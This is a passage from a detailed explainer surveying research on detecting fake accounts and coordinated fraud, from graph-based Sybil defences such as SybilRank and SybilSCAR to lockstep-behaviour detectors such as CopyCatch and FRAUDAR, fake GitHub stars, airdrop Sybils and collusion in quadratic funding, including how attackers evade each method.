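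Neither method does well with new accounts, and Íntegro's deployment left out anyone who had joined in the previous 30 days. Reviewers found six fakes in a sample of 100 such newcomers, and one of the fakes had already befriended 103 real users. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, an algorithm for catching new fakes on Facebook. It uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fakes and from real users. With only a few requests, it could tell new fakes from new real users with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

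### Learning from known fakes

SybilRank and Íntegro spread trust only from known honest accounts, although platforms also have lists of accounts they have caught sending spam or malware. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) uses both kinds of label. It starts by treating each unlabelled account as equally likely to be honest or fake, and assumes that two friends usually have the same label. A parameter w sets the strength of this assumption, and most of the experiments use w = 0.9.

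Suppose Eve has three friends, and the platform knows that two are honest and one is fake. With w = 0.9, each honest friend multiplies the odds that Eve is honest by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the fake friend divides them by 9. Her odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 9 to 1, a 90% chance that she is honest.

Most accounts have friends whose labels are also unknown, so SybilBelief has to estimate all the labels together. In each round, every account sends each friend a message that summarises the evidence from its other friends only, so that the same evidence isn't passed back and forth between the two. This procedure, called loopy belief propagation, gives exact probabilities in a network without loops. Real friendship networks have many loops, so the probabilities are approximate and may never settle, though ten rounds gave good results in the experiments.

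SybilBelief tolerates wrong labels well. In a synthetic network where 49% of the labels were wrong, it accepted about three times as many fakes as with correct labels and rejected fewer than three of 1,000 honest accounts. When Gong and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong on graphs from real social networks, SybilRank's ranking became much worse, while SybilBelief's hardly changed. A few mislabeled seeds greatly distort SybilRank's ranking because they put trust directly into the Sybil region, whereas in SybilBelief the correct labels outweigh them.

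Gong and colleagues acknowledge that all the fake accounts in these tests were artificial. They generated the Sybil region with a standard network model or copied it from the honest region, then added attack edges at random. The results provide little evidence about attackers who plan their edges or corrupt the labels that matter most to them.

### One update rule for both families

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* that the random-walk methods and SybilBelief both repeatedly update an account's score from its friends' scores and anything the platform already knew about the account. Random-walk methods add up the friends' influences, which is fast and always settles on final scores. SybilBelief multiplies them, which handles wrong labels better but means storing and updating a message in each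 direction along every friendship.

Their own method, SybilSCAR, starts from the multiplying rule and simplifies it. Let p be the probability that a friend is fake and w the probability that two friends have the same label. Judging by that friend alone, the probability that Eve is fake is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

If p = 0.8 and w = 0.9, this comes to 0.74. The calculation is easier with distances from 0.5, the point of complete uncertainty. The friend is 0.3 above it, and Eve is 2 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.24, above it. When these distances are small, multiplying the friends' influences gives nearly the same result as adding the distances. SybilSCAR therefore uses

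(Eve's distance) = (her prior distance) + the sum over her friends of 2(w − 0.5)(p − 0.5)

One version of SybilSCAR divides each friend's influence by the number of friends Eve has, so the sum becomes an average. If Eve has no label of her own and her four friends have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their distances from 0.5 are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The average distance is 0.1, which is added to 0.5 to give Eve a new probability of being fake of 0.6. SybilSCAR repeats this for every account until the probabilities stop changing. It ran about ten times as fast as SybilBelief because it stores no messages.

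Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on actual fake accounts in a Twitter graph with 41.7 million accounts and 1.2 billion edges. Among the 10,000 accounts each method ranked as most likely to be fake, the share that were fake was 95.8% for SybilSCAR, 77.5% for SybilBelief and 0.33% for SybilRank.

SybilRank did much worse on Twitter than at Tuenti, where it had been right about 90% of the time. One likely reason is that it made no use of the known fakes. Another is that it was designed for friendships that both sides accept, whereas following someone on Twitter doesn't normally require that person's consent. A method's score on one network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

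### Smoothing labels over the graph

In *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering*, Furutani, Shibahara and colleagues (2022) interpret these methods as all doing the same kind of filtering. A low-pass filter for sound keeps slow vibrations and removes fast ones. On a graph, a pattern of scores is low-frequency if friends mostly have similar scores. The pattern "honest accounts high, fakes low" changes only across attack edges, so it is low-frequency when attack edges are few, and the filter keeps it. A single wrong label differs from the labels around it, so it is mostly high-frequency and the filter removes most of it.

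SybilRank, SybilBelief, SybilSCAR and two related methods start with a few labels and smooth them over the graph, which strengthens patterns that vary slowly across the graph relative to those that vary quickly. The methods differ in how sharply they filter and in how they define frequency. In SybilRank, a pattern with frequency λ keeps a fraction (1 − λ)ᵏ of its strength after k rounds, before the method divides each account's score by its number of friends.

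In the example with Ana and the seller, the pattern that separates honest accounts from fakes has a frequency of about 0.11. After three rounds it keeps 0.89³, or about 70%, of its strength, while the patterns that distinguish accounts within each group keep about 10% or less. After fifty rounds the pattern that separates honest accounts from fakes is down to about 0.2%, and only the flat pattern, which has a frequency of 0, remains at full strength. SybilRank therefore has to run long enough to remove the differences within each group, but stop before it also removes the difference between honest accounts and fakes.

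Furutani and colleagues used this analysis to design a filter, SybilHeat, and report that it performed consistently well on synthetic and real networks with different structures. But no such filter can recover a pattern that isn't smooth. If most of each fake account's friends are honest, smoothing will make the fake accounts look honest.

Graph neural networks extend the same idea. Many use graph convolution, another name for this kind of filtering. Each layer combines an account's own details, such as its age and posting habits, with a summary of its neighbours' details. The network learns how to combine them from labelled accounts, whereas SybilRank and SybilSCAR use rules chosen by hand. A trained network can therefore detect signs of fake accounts that nobody thought to specify, but it can also learn patterns specific to the platform or attackers in its training data. Good scores on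 held-out accounts from the same platform don't rule this out, so a detector needs testing on a new network before anyone relies on it there.

### Changing edges to escape detection

The seller can freely add or remove links among her own accounts. Cao and colleagues tested the effect by raising each fake's links to other fakes from 4 to 40. EigenTrust's ranking got worse, but SybilRank's got better. SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of links, and the extra links raised that number for the fakes without bringing in more trust from outside.

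The seller would therefore do better against SybilRank with fewer internal links. The same seems to hold for SybilSCAR, since the limit on accepted fakes proven for a simplified version gets looser as the fakes' average number of links falls. Sparse links also defeat methods that look for tight communities. On a Facebook sample with 5,000 simulated fakes that had only four random links each, one such method did worse than guessing, ranking most fakes above honest accounts.

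Adding too many fakes can also expose an attack, as it did with SybilInfer. When Gong and colleagues added fakes while keeping the number of attack edges fixed, SybilBelief's errors first rose and then fell. An attacker who knows the method can look for the number of fakes that does the most damage.

Attack edges take more effort, and their position matters. Cao and colleagues gave 5,000 fakes only 200 attack edges and moved those edges closer and closer to a seed. All six methods they compared got worse, though SybilRank was the most stable. In a similar test by Boshmaf and colleagues, Íntegro did slightly worse than SybilRank when the fakes were very close to the seeds. Íntegro's low weights slow trust in both directions, so trust that has leaked into the Sybil region is less likely to return. The usual protection is to choose many seeds at random and keep them secret, so the attacker has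 to guess where they are.

An attacker who can't find the seeds can befriend more real users instead. Boshmaf and colleagues replayed a real infiltration of Facebook, in which 65 automated accounts gained 748 friendships with real users, then simulated a larger attack with about 35,000 attack edges. As the edges accumulated, the chance that SybilRank placed a random honest account above a random fake one fell to nearly 70%, while the chance with Íntegro stayed above 92%.

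With enough attack edges, the links alone no longer contain the answer. Furutani and colleagues cite a mathematical result about random networks made up of two groups of equal size. If an account has on average i friends in its own group and o in the other, a method can detect the groups from the links only if

i − o > √(i + o)

With ten friends per account, the difference has to be more than about 3.2, so the groups become undetectable once accounts average about 3.4 friends on the other side. With 100 friends per account, the seller would need about 45 of each fake's friends to be honest. In the ten-friend case, four honest friends per fake would cost her about ten cents at $26 per 1,000 connections, if the people she paid for were real. These figures only indicate the scale, because actual networks are not random and fakes rarely make up half of them. The limit doesn't apply to methods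 that use other information, such as Íntegro's predictions about which users accept friend requests from strangers.

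## Whether fake accounts really sit apart in the graph

Graph defences assume that honest people form one well-connected region and that only a few links, called attack edges, join it to the fakes. Most tests of these defences built in both conditions, because the researchers added the fakes themselves and chose the number of attack edges. Measurements of real networks, and of fakes that real attackers created, show that both assumptions often fail.

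### How quickly real networks mix

Yu and colleagues supported the assumption of fast mixing by running SybilLimit on three social networks with routes of 10 or 15 steps. It worked about as well as they expected. In 2010, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim objected in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* that this test of mixing was indirect and covered too few networks. They measured mixing directly on fifteen datasets, the largest with 1.1 million accounts.

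They used a distance, ε, to express how much a walk's position still depends on where it started. If ε is 0.1, the chance of finding the walk in any given group of accounts is within 10 percentage points of its long-run value. From the worst starting account, the number of steps needed to get that close is at least

μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1/(2ε))

where μ is the second-largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, of the table of step probabilities. It approaches 1 as a network's bottlenecks get tighter. For DBLP, a network of researchers linked by joint papers, μ is about 0.9975, so a walk needs at least 320 steps. The published eigenvalues give these minimum lengths for ε = 0.1:

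| Network | Accounts | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia votes | 7,066 | 7 |
| Facebook (two samples) | 1,000,000 each | 45 and 100 |
| Slashdot | 82,168 | 64 |
| Enron email | 33,696 | 227 |
| DBLP | 614,981 | 320 |
| YouTube | 1,134,890 | 396 |
| LiveJournal (two samples) | 1,000,000 each | 1,312 and 2,638 |

An ε of 0.1 is also lenient, since the theory behind these defences requires about 0.000001 in a network of a million people.

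The formula describes the worst starting point, and walks from most accounts mix in fewer steps. When Mohaisen and colleagues tried every starting point in three small networks of physicists, most still needed more than 15 steps. But slow mixing in this strict sense doesn't always make a defence fail. In *SoK*, a 2013 survey of these methods, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues ran SybilLimit on a Facebook network from New Orleans with 63,392 accounts. The formula gives that network a minimum of about 430 steps. SybilLimit still separated honest accounts from fakes very well there with walks of fewer than 25 steps, though it did poorly on DBLP.

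SybilLimit's designers had also improved the mixing by repeatedly removing everyone with fewer than five friends. This removes 36% of accounts on the New Orleans network and 86% on a network of Wikipedia editors, and SybilLimit in effect treats all of them as fakes.

Mixing also tended to be slowest in networks where links require people to know each other, such as co-authorship networks. LiveJournal was an exception, mixing slowest of all even though its users can link to strangers. If this pattern holds more generally, these methods reject honest people most often in the networks where attackers find it hardest to form links.

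### How easily a fake makes friends

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2012) tested how hard it is to create attack edges by running automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Facebook's defences did not reliably detect or stop the infiltration while it was happening. According to a summary by the email security company Vircom, there were 102 accounts, with attractive photos taken from a site where users rate one another's looks. People accepted up to 80% of the accounts' friend requests, though that figure is a maximum, not an average. Wei, Xu and colleagues, in *SybilDefender*, cite an earlier Facebook experiment in which people accepted about 20% of requests from a bogus account.

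Even a low acceptance rate can give an attacker many attack edges, because sending friend requests takes little effort. Boshmaf's main concern in *A Quick Survey of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* is that an attacker can end up with more attack edges than fakes. To test Íntegro, Boshmaf and colleagues replayed the friendships of 65 automated accounts, which had about eleven real friends each, and so about eleven attack edges. A defense that allows ten fakes per attack edge doesn't restrict an attacker whose fakes have that many.

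Alvisi and colleagues worked out when the gap between the real and fake regions disappears. They measured the gap by conductance, which for a group is the number of links leaving it divided by the sum of its members' friend counts. A network's conductance is the lowest value for any group that holds no more than half of its links. They made a complete fake copy of the New Orleans network and had the attacker send as many friend requests as the original had friendships, about 817,000.

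When real users accepted 1% of these requests, the attacker gained 8,119 attack edges and the estimated conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, which made the fake half easy to see. When they accepted 10%, the attacker gained 81,434 attack edges and the estimated conductance was back at 0.020, so the boundary with the fakes was no more visible than the gaps among real users. At the underground price of $26 per 1,000 connections, those 81,434 edges would cost about $2,100.

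### Fakes that keep to themselves

If the seller's accounts can make real friends, they have little need to befriend one another. Yang and colleagues found this pattern on Renren, then China's largest social network. Alvisi and colleagues report that the fake accounts there were mostly isolated from one another and each had many links to real users, rather than forming large clusters behind a few attack edges.

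Tuenti's fakes looked very different, with large clusters arranged in stars, meshes and trees. But SybilRank found those clusters, and it is good at finding clustered fakes. It could have missed isolated fakes among the higher-ranked accounts, so the Tuenti trial doesn't show that clustering is typical.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated a Renren-style attack on the New Orleans network and measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random fake. Guessing would score 0.5. SybilGuard scored 0.44, SybilLimit 0.45 and Gatekeeper 0.49. The methods probably did worse than guessing because the fakes were better connected to the honest region than many honest accounts were.

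Yang and colleagues had more success with two simple checks. They measured the share of an account's friend requests that people accepted and the account's clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs among its friends who are also friends with each other. Real people's friends often know one another, while strangers chosen at random rarely do. Flagging accounts with less than 50% of requests accepted and a clustering coefficient below 0.01 caught over 98% of fakes and fewer than 0.5% of real users. On a platform with a million real users and 10,000 fakes, that would mean catching about 9,800 fakes and wrongly flagging up to 5,000 people.

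An attacker who knows the rule can easily evade it. An account with ten friends has 45 pairs of friends, so a single pair who know each other brings its coefficient to 0.022, which clears the account. The seller can arrange this by having the account befriend two of her other fakes that are friends with each other.

### Honest strangers who look like fakes

Honest people may form several clusters even when fake accounts form a separate one. Viswanath and colleagues explain that each detection scheme in effect ranks all accounts relative to a trusted one, then accepts those above some cut-off. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilInfer produce similar rankings because they all put the trusted account's community first.

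Suppose Ana belongs to an honest group of 500 people. Ten links connect it to another honest group of 500, and ten more connect it to 500 fake accounts that are linked to one another in the same way as the second group. The scheme's parameters set the cut-off for accepting accounts, but no setting can separate the two outside groups, because the graph contains no information that distinguishes them. A cut-off low enough to accept the honest group also accepts the 500 fakes, so keeping the fakes out means rejecting 500 honest people.

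Real networks often contain close groups with few links to the rest. Viswanath and colleagues cite studies that found many small groups of this kind at the edges of large social networks. Research collaborations and software projects can also split into separate communities, even when everyone in them has many connections. Limiting people to their own community might be acceptable when they store backups with friends, but a marketplace has to let them deal with strangers.

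Since the schemes detect communities anyway, a platform might use a standard community-detection algorithm. One by Mislove did about as well as SybilLimit in tests. It starts with Ana's account and repeatedly adds the neighbouring account that gives the group the lowest conductance.

Alvisi and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat this with two attack edges. She connects two fakes to one honest person and arranges all her fakes in a chain, each linked to the two before it and the two after it. Once the algorithm starts along the chain, each new fake turns two of the group's outgoing links into internal ones and adds two new outgoing links. The number of outgoing links stays the same while the group grows, so its conductance keeps falling. The algorithm treats lower conductance as a better community, so it eventually accepts every fake.

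### A list of trustworthy neighbours

Alvisi and colleagues concluded that classifying every account was unrealistic. They proposed instead to give each honest user a list, as long as she needs, of the accounts she has most reason to trust. For example, someone looking for twenty backup partners doesn't need to have a million accounts classified.

They built this list with Andersen, Chung and Lang's ACL algorithm. It uses personalised PageRank with restarts at Ana's account and then, like SybilRank, divides each score by the account's number of friends. This method favours nearby accounts, a bias that hurt EigenTrust on a whole platform but suits a local list.

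ACL works without simulating the walks. Ana starts with one unit of unsettled trust. If the chance of jumping back is 10% and she has three friends, she keeps 0.1 permanently, holds back 0.45 to process later and sends 0.15 to each friend. Her friends then do the same with what they receive. The process stops when everyone's unsettled trust is small compared with their number of friends. Most of the network never receives any trust, so the running time depends on the accuracy Ana wants, not the size of the platform.

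The guarantee is also local, so it holds even if other communities are slow to mix with Ana's. Suppose her community has s members, a walk inside it mixes in τ steps, and far fewer than s/τ links lead out of it. Then for almost every starting member, nearly all of the first s accounts on the list belong to the community. A few members, such as those next to an attack edge, may still get bad lists.

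On the New Orleans network, ACL did about as well against a 5% acceptance rate as SybilLimit did against 1%, so it withstood roughly five times as many attack edges. It also needed no trimming and worked well on DBLP. In another test, with 50,000 attack edges and 10,000 fakes, ACL and Mislove's algorithm both produced almost perfect rankings. But two well-placed attack edges can defeat Mislove's algorithm, so a good result against a standard simulated attack is weak evidence that an algorithm can withstand a deliberate one.

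ACL had no clear advantage over the older methods against Renren-style fakes. It scored 0.37, worse than SybilLimit's 0.45 and close to the 0.34 of Mislove's algorithm. In the test with 50,000 attack edges, those edges belonged to accounts the attacker had taken over, and the fakes she created had no honest friends, whereas each fake on Renren had many.

Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommended combining ACL with simple checks that force fakes to cluster. Suppose a platform flags any account that has fewer than half of its friend requests accepted, and real people accept 10% of the seller's. If she sends ten requests to real people, one is accepted. To reach half, she has to send eight more to her own accounts, which makes nine acceptances out of eighteen. She now has eight links among her fakes for every attack edge, which is closer to the pattern that graph methods can detect.

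How much this helps depends on how readily people accept requests from strangers. If they accept 20% of an attacker's requests, she needs three internal links per attack edge to pass the check, and if they accept half or more, she doesn't need any.

### Replacing fakes and friends over time

The limits on fakes apply at a single moment, so an attacker can use more fakes over time by replacing them. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks that never exceed the permitted number of fakes or attack edges. If the limit allows the seller thirty fakes, she can vote with thirty, delete them, register thirty more and vote again. After ten rounds she has cast 300 votes. Blocking an account that misbehaves achieves little, because a new one can take its place. Replacements were also cheap when the attacks were published, at $6 for a thousand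 email accounts and $40 for a thousand Twitter accounts.

Replacing fake accounts can remove the limit SybilLimit places on them. SybilLimit lets Ana accept more people through one of her last edges only while the number accepted through that edge stays close to the average. The seller registers fakes at the ends of honest routes, gets Ana to accept them, and then replaces them with new ones. Each acceptance raises an edge's count, and deleting the fake doesn't lower it again. If this pushes the average from 100 to 1,000, a limit of four times the average rises from 400 to 4,000, and fifty stray routes can admit 200,000 fakes instead of 20,000. Liu and colleagues carried out the attack on a Facebook network of 46,952 users, with only ten malicious accounts and 80 attack edges. The number of fakes that a user in Ana's position could be made to accept grew with each round.

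Attackers can replace friendships too. In a synthetic network with 1,000 honest accounts, 1,000 fakes and 100 attack edges, the attacker kept the edges that SybilInfer had missed and replaced the others with edges closer to the trust seed. SybilInfer's detection got worse over ten rounds, even though half of the honest users never accepted a fake. An attacker can do this without being told where the seed is, because she can get clues from which of her fakes survive. Keeping seeds secret therefore protects less than it appears to, and Liu and colleagues suggest changing them regularly.

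Attackers can turn some defences against honest users. SumUp reduces the capacity of every edge that carried a false vote, including edges between honest people. The seller can therefore cut off a chosen person's route to the vote collector by repeatedly casting false votes along the same paths. A heavier penalty for edges near the voter who cheated would make this attack harder.

For SybilLimit, Liu and colleagues suggest processing new registrations in batches, which makes the attacker wait between rounds. Honest newcomers also have to wait, and a patient attacker still succeeds eventually.

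### Whether stronger links restore the guarantee

Yu's advice to count only links that show real trust is a reasonable reply to the Facebook and Renren results. Wei and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is a Facebook application they built, in which users mark each contact as "Friend" or "Stranger" so that the platform can drop the strangers before it looks for fakes. Users did mark some contacts as strangers. The other is an activity network, which keeps a link only if the two people have interacted, for example by posting on each other's pages.

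They also ran their detection method, SybilDefender, on a Facebook network of 3.1 million users, with walks more likely to follow links with more interaction. Its error rates stayed low. But they fixed the number of attack edges at 1,000 and gave the links among fakes a typical amount of activity. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on a network with weighted links. It doesn't test whether requiring interaction keeps the number of attack edges down, which the reply depends on.

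Wei and colleagues concede that activity makes attack edges harder to get but doesn't prevent them, since automated accounts can interact with people too. Liu and colleagues describe the remaining protection as a budget. If the seller can spend $100 a week and each active friendship costs her $2 a week in conversation, she can maintain 50 attack edges. She would face no such limit if friendships cost nothing once accepted, and the limit weakens if AI agents make conversation cheaper.

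A weekly budget limits how many friendships an attacker can keep at once, but she can let some lapse and spend the money on others. The attack on SybilLimit's counts succeeded on a network built from interactions. Such networks change faster than friendship networks even when nobody is attacking, so a new friendship looks less suspicious in them.

Removing friendships with no recorded interaction would also cut links between honest people. The Facebook data that Wei and colleagues used contain 28.4 million friendships but only 17.6 million recorded interactions, so at least 38% of the friendships had no recorded interaction. Many quiet but genuine users would have few links left or none, and SybilLimit already does badly with such users. Ratings avoid this problem because old friends who rarely write to each other can still vouch for each other. But ratings depend on people bothering to rate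 their contacts, and on an attacker being unable to pass as someone those people know.

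## Finding groups that act together

Someone who sells likes from fake accounts can buy those accounts real friends, but she is paid for the likes. If a client orders 1,000 likes, 1,000 of her accounts have to like the client's page, usually before a deadline. A platform can therefore look for groups of accounts that act on the same targets at around the same time, regardless of who knows whom. This also catches some collusion, since real people who sell their likes have to like the same pages as everyone else on the job.

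Methods for finding groups that act together use a graph that links accounts to targets, such as pages, products or software projects. Each edge records an account's action on a target and the time of that action. Honest people share targets too, so every method in this family needs a rule for how much agreement is suspicious.

### Likes in lockstep

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook was already running on page likes. The detector flags a group when at least n accounts have all liked the same m pages, and the group's likes for each page fall within a set period. Facebook keeps its settings secret, but the published example uses 20 accounts, 5 pages and one week. A looser version lets each account miss a few of the pages, so an attacker can't avoid detection just by leaving out an occasional like.

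CopyCatch uses a separate one-week window for each page. If twenty accounts like one page together in January, another in March and three more in July, CopyCatch flags them, so a seller of likes can't avoid detection by leaving her accounts idle between orders.

Finding every colluding group exactly would take too long on a graph with billions of likes. CopyCatch instead starts from a randomly chosen like and gathers accounts that liked the same page at about the same time. It looks for other pages these accounts liked in common, keeps the accounts that match on enough of them, adjusts the time windows and repeats. It runs many of these searches at once from different starting points.

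Suppose the seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 clients. Without a detector, she could deliver 100,000 likes. Under the example settings, if she fills the orders one at a time with as many accounts as she can, the first four clients get 1,000 likes each. From the fifth client on, a twentieth account would complete a forbidden group, so the other 96 clients get 19 likes each. The total is 5,824 likes. After that, she can add fewer than 20 likes a week to any page.

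But a seller of fake likes can do better by planning ahead instead of filling one order at a time. If each of her 1,000 accounts likes ten of the hundred clients' pages at random, every client gets about 100 likes, 10,000 in total, and the chance that any twenty accounts share five pages is negligible. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their limit covers only the one-order-at-a-time strategy, which they say many sellers use. The seller doesn't need the best possible strategy, which depends on a mathematical problem that has been open since 1951.

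In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and all 22 had used deceit. With a sample this small, the true share of innocent groups among those caught could still be as high as one in eight. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions that liked pages from real people's accounts, and four came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. A method that looks for fake accounts would therefore have been unsuitable for 17 of the 22 groups.

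### From likes to any repeated action

A user can like a page only once but can log in or upload photos many times. CopyCatch becomes very slow when actions repeat, while Facebook's SynchroTrap handles both kinds. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes how SynchroTrap compares pairs of accounts. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

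The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions, with each matched pair counted as one action. If two accounts log in from the same address ten and eight times in a week, and six pairs of logins match, their similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, and each connected set of accounts becomes a group. Two accounts with no matching actions can end up in the same group if a chain of similar accounts connects them. This helps detect loosely organised attacks, but it can also include accounts that aren't involved.

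To limit that risk, Facebook ignored groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, so it would have missed the seller's fifty accounts. It cancelled an account's actions only if they matched those of the rest of the group, because the owner of a hijacked account may have been using it normally at the same time.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. About 1.9 million of them had escaped Facebook's other defences. Security staff checked random samples and confirmed 99% of the accounts caught for page likes, 99.7% of those caught for Instagram follows, and all of those caught in the other three applications. Even at those rates, the first two groups would include roughly 9,000 innocent accounts that month.

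Cao and colleagues then looked up the detected accounts in SybilRank's ranking of the Facebook friendship graph. Of the accounts caught installing rogue apps, 80% were in the lowest quarter, so friendship links would have revealed many of them. But some accounts were in the middle or near the top, especially those that uploaded spam photos. Attackers probably preferred well-connected accounts for this because more people would see the photos.

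### Searching for the densest block

Fake accounts can also hide by doing ordinary things between fraudulent tasks, such as following celebrities. This is called camouflage, and it can fool methods that look for accounts with few links to the rest of the graph. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a search that these extra links can't weaken.

FRAUDAR scores a block, meaning any set of accounts and targets, by adding up the weights of the edges inside it and dividing by the number of accounts and targets. An edge to a popular target weighs less. If d is the number of followers a target has, the weight can be

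1 / ln(d + 5)

Suppose ten fake accounts each follow the same five clients, who have no other followers. Each edge weighs 1/ln(15), or 0.37, so the fifty edges add up to about 18.5. Dividing by the 15 accounts and targets gives a score of 1.23. Elsewhere on the site, 10,000 fans all follow the same five celebrities, and to blend in, the fakes follow those celebrities as well:

| Block | Score with equal weights | Score with FRAUDAR's weights |
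|---|---|---|
| Ten fakes and five clients | 3.33 | 1.23 |
| The same block plus the five celebrities | 5.00 | 1.19 |
| The 10,000 fans and five celebrities | 5.00 | 0.54 |

With equal edge weights, the celebrities' fans look more suspicious than the fake accounts, but with FRAUDAR's weights, the fake accounts and their clients have the highest score. Camouflage doesn't lower that score, because the score counts only edges between the fake accounts and their clients, and the weights of those edges depend on how many followers the clients have.

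A large graph has too many possible blocks to check them all, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring block produced along the way, which always scores at least half as high as the best possible block.

Hooi and colleagues found a block of more than 4,000 accounts in a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion edges. Most of the accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers, which is good evidence that the block was fraudulent.

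The seller can still lower the score by making the block sparser, though this takes more accounts. If she uses 25 accounts instead of ten and each follows only two clients, every client still gets ten followers, but the score falls to 0.62, close to the fans' 0.54. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that this tactic weakens FRAUDAR. It cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in which three million fake accounts followed only twenty targets. Only about 3.3 in every million possible links within that group existed, close to the figure for ordinary users.

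### Six million suspected stars on GitHub

On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, users can star a project, and developers often use the number of stars to decide which software to trust. More than a dozen sellers offer stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and some project owners trade stars with one another or give gifts for them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) counts stars obtained in any of these ways as fake, so it covers collusion between real users as well as Sybil attacks.

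The StarScout tool searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. The other is lockstep, which StarScout detects by using CopyCatch to find groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects, where each project received at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. It found 1.06 million suspicious stars from the single-star accounts and 4.93 million from lockstep.

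Fake accounts also star well-known projects as camouflage, so receiving fake stars doesn't prove that a project bought them. He et al. therefore kept only projects where suspicious stars exceeded 10% of the all-time total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up most of the stars received. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. Suspected campaigns peaked in July 2024, when they involved about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month.

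Many of these projects were probably malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Others promoted AI tools or blockchain software. Bought stars helped a project attract real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's trending page in the five programming languages the study could check.

When the researchers tested StarScout on a known malware campaign, it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. They couldn't measure false alarms directly, so they checked how many of the flagged projects GitHub had deleted. It had deleted 90% of them, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This is strong evidence that most of the flagged projects were abusive in some way. It is weaker evidence that their stars were fake, because GitHub may have removed them for malware or copyright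 violations, and it is weaker still for the 1,783 projects that remained online. He and colleagues note that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly flag about 180 projects.

### Wallets with the same source of money

New cryptocurrency projects often hold airdrops, which give free tokens to early users. Each wallet can claim a share, so one person has reason to open fifty wallets and make each look like a separate user. That person then has to use the project's software from every wallet, and every transaction is public.

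A new wallet has to receive money before it can pay transaction fees. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) treats wallets as nodes and transactions as edges, then looks for wallets that received tokens from the same source and later behaved alike. If one wallet sends $10 to each of fifty new wallets, and all fifty make the same three trades in the same order, they probably have the same owner. The same approach can be used on wallets that review AI agents.

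*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses a graph search to find suspicious wallets, then analyses each user's behaviour to remove innocent ones. The second stage matters because thousands of customers who have never met may all receive money from the same large exchange. An investigator can ignore transfers from known exchanges, but the seller can then withdraw money from an exchange to each wallet separately. If each withdrawal costs $1, hiding the common source of fifty wallets costs her $50, which is worthwhile whenever the extra tokens are worth more than that. She also has to vary the trades.

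### Discounting pairs that agree too often

A system can also give less weight to pairs of participants who support each other unusually often, without deciding whether anyone is fake. This can be used in quadratic funding, which divides a fund among public projects. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed that each project receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who give $1 each would bring a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would bring it only $100. The fund pays the difference between a project's donations and the amount it receives.

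The formula assumes that donors act independently. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, shows what happens if they don't. Two people each give $1,000 to a fake project that they own. The project receives (√1,000 + √1,000)², or $4,000, so they double their money. Larger donations would earn them a larger profit.

The proposed remedy uses the fact that the subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. If two people give a and b to the same project, the fund adds 2√(ab) on their behalf. Let s be the sum of √(ab) over every project they both support. The fund multiplies the pair's subsidy by

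M / (M + s)

where M is an amount the fund's operator chooses. No pair can then draw more than 2M in total, however much they give. With M = $25, the two colluders have s = 1,000, and their subsidy falls from $2,000 to about $49. Two strangers who each gave $1 to the same project have s = 1 and keep 96% of theirs.

The discount only slightly reduces the subsidy to a group that uses each account only once. If the seller's fifty accounts give $1 each to her own project, every pair has s = 1, and the subsidy falls only from $2,450 to $2,356. The discount grows if she reuses the accounts, but she can replace them with new ones. The formula therefore still relies on something else to stop people from opening many accounts.

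It also penalises honest people with the same interests. A reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies* gives the example of people who support every climate change project because they care about the issue. If two of them each give $1 to the same fifty climate projects, s is 50 and they lose two-thirds of their subsidy, even if they have never spoken. Whether this is unfair depends on the fund's aim. A fund that wants to reward agreement between people who usually differ might accept it, but one that wants to measure total support would get an inaccurate result.

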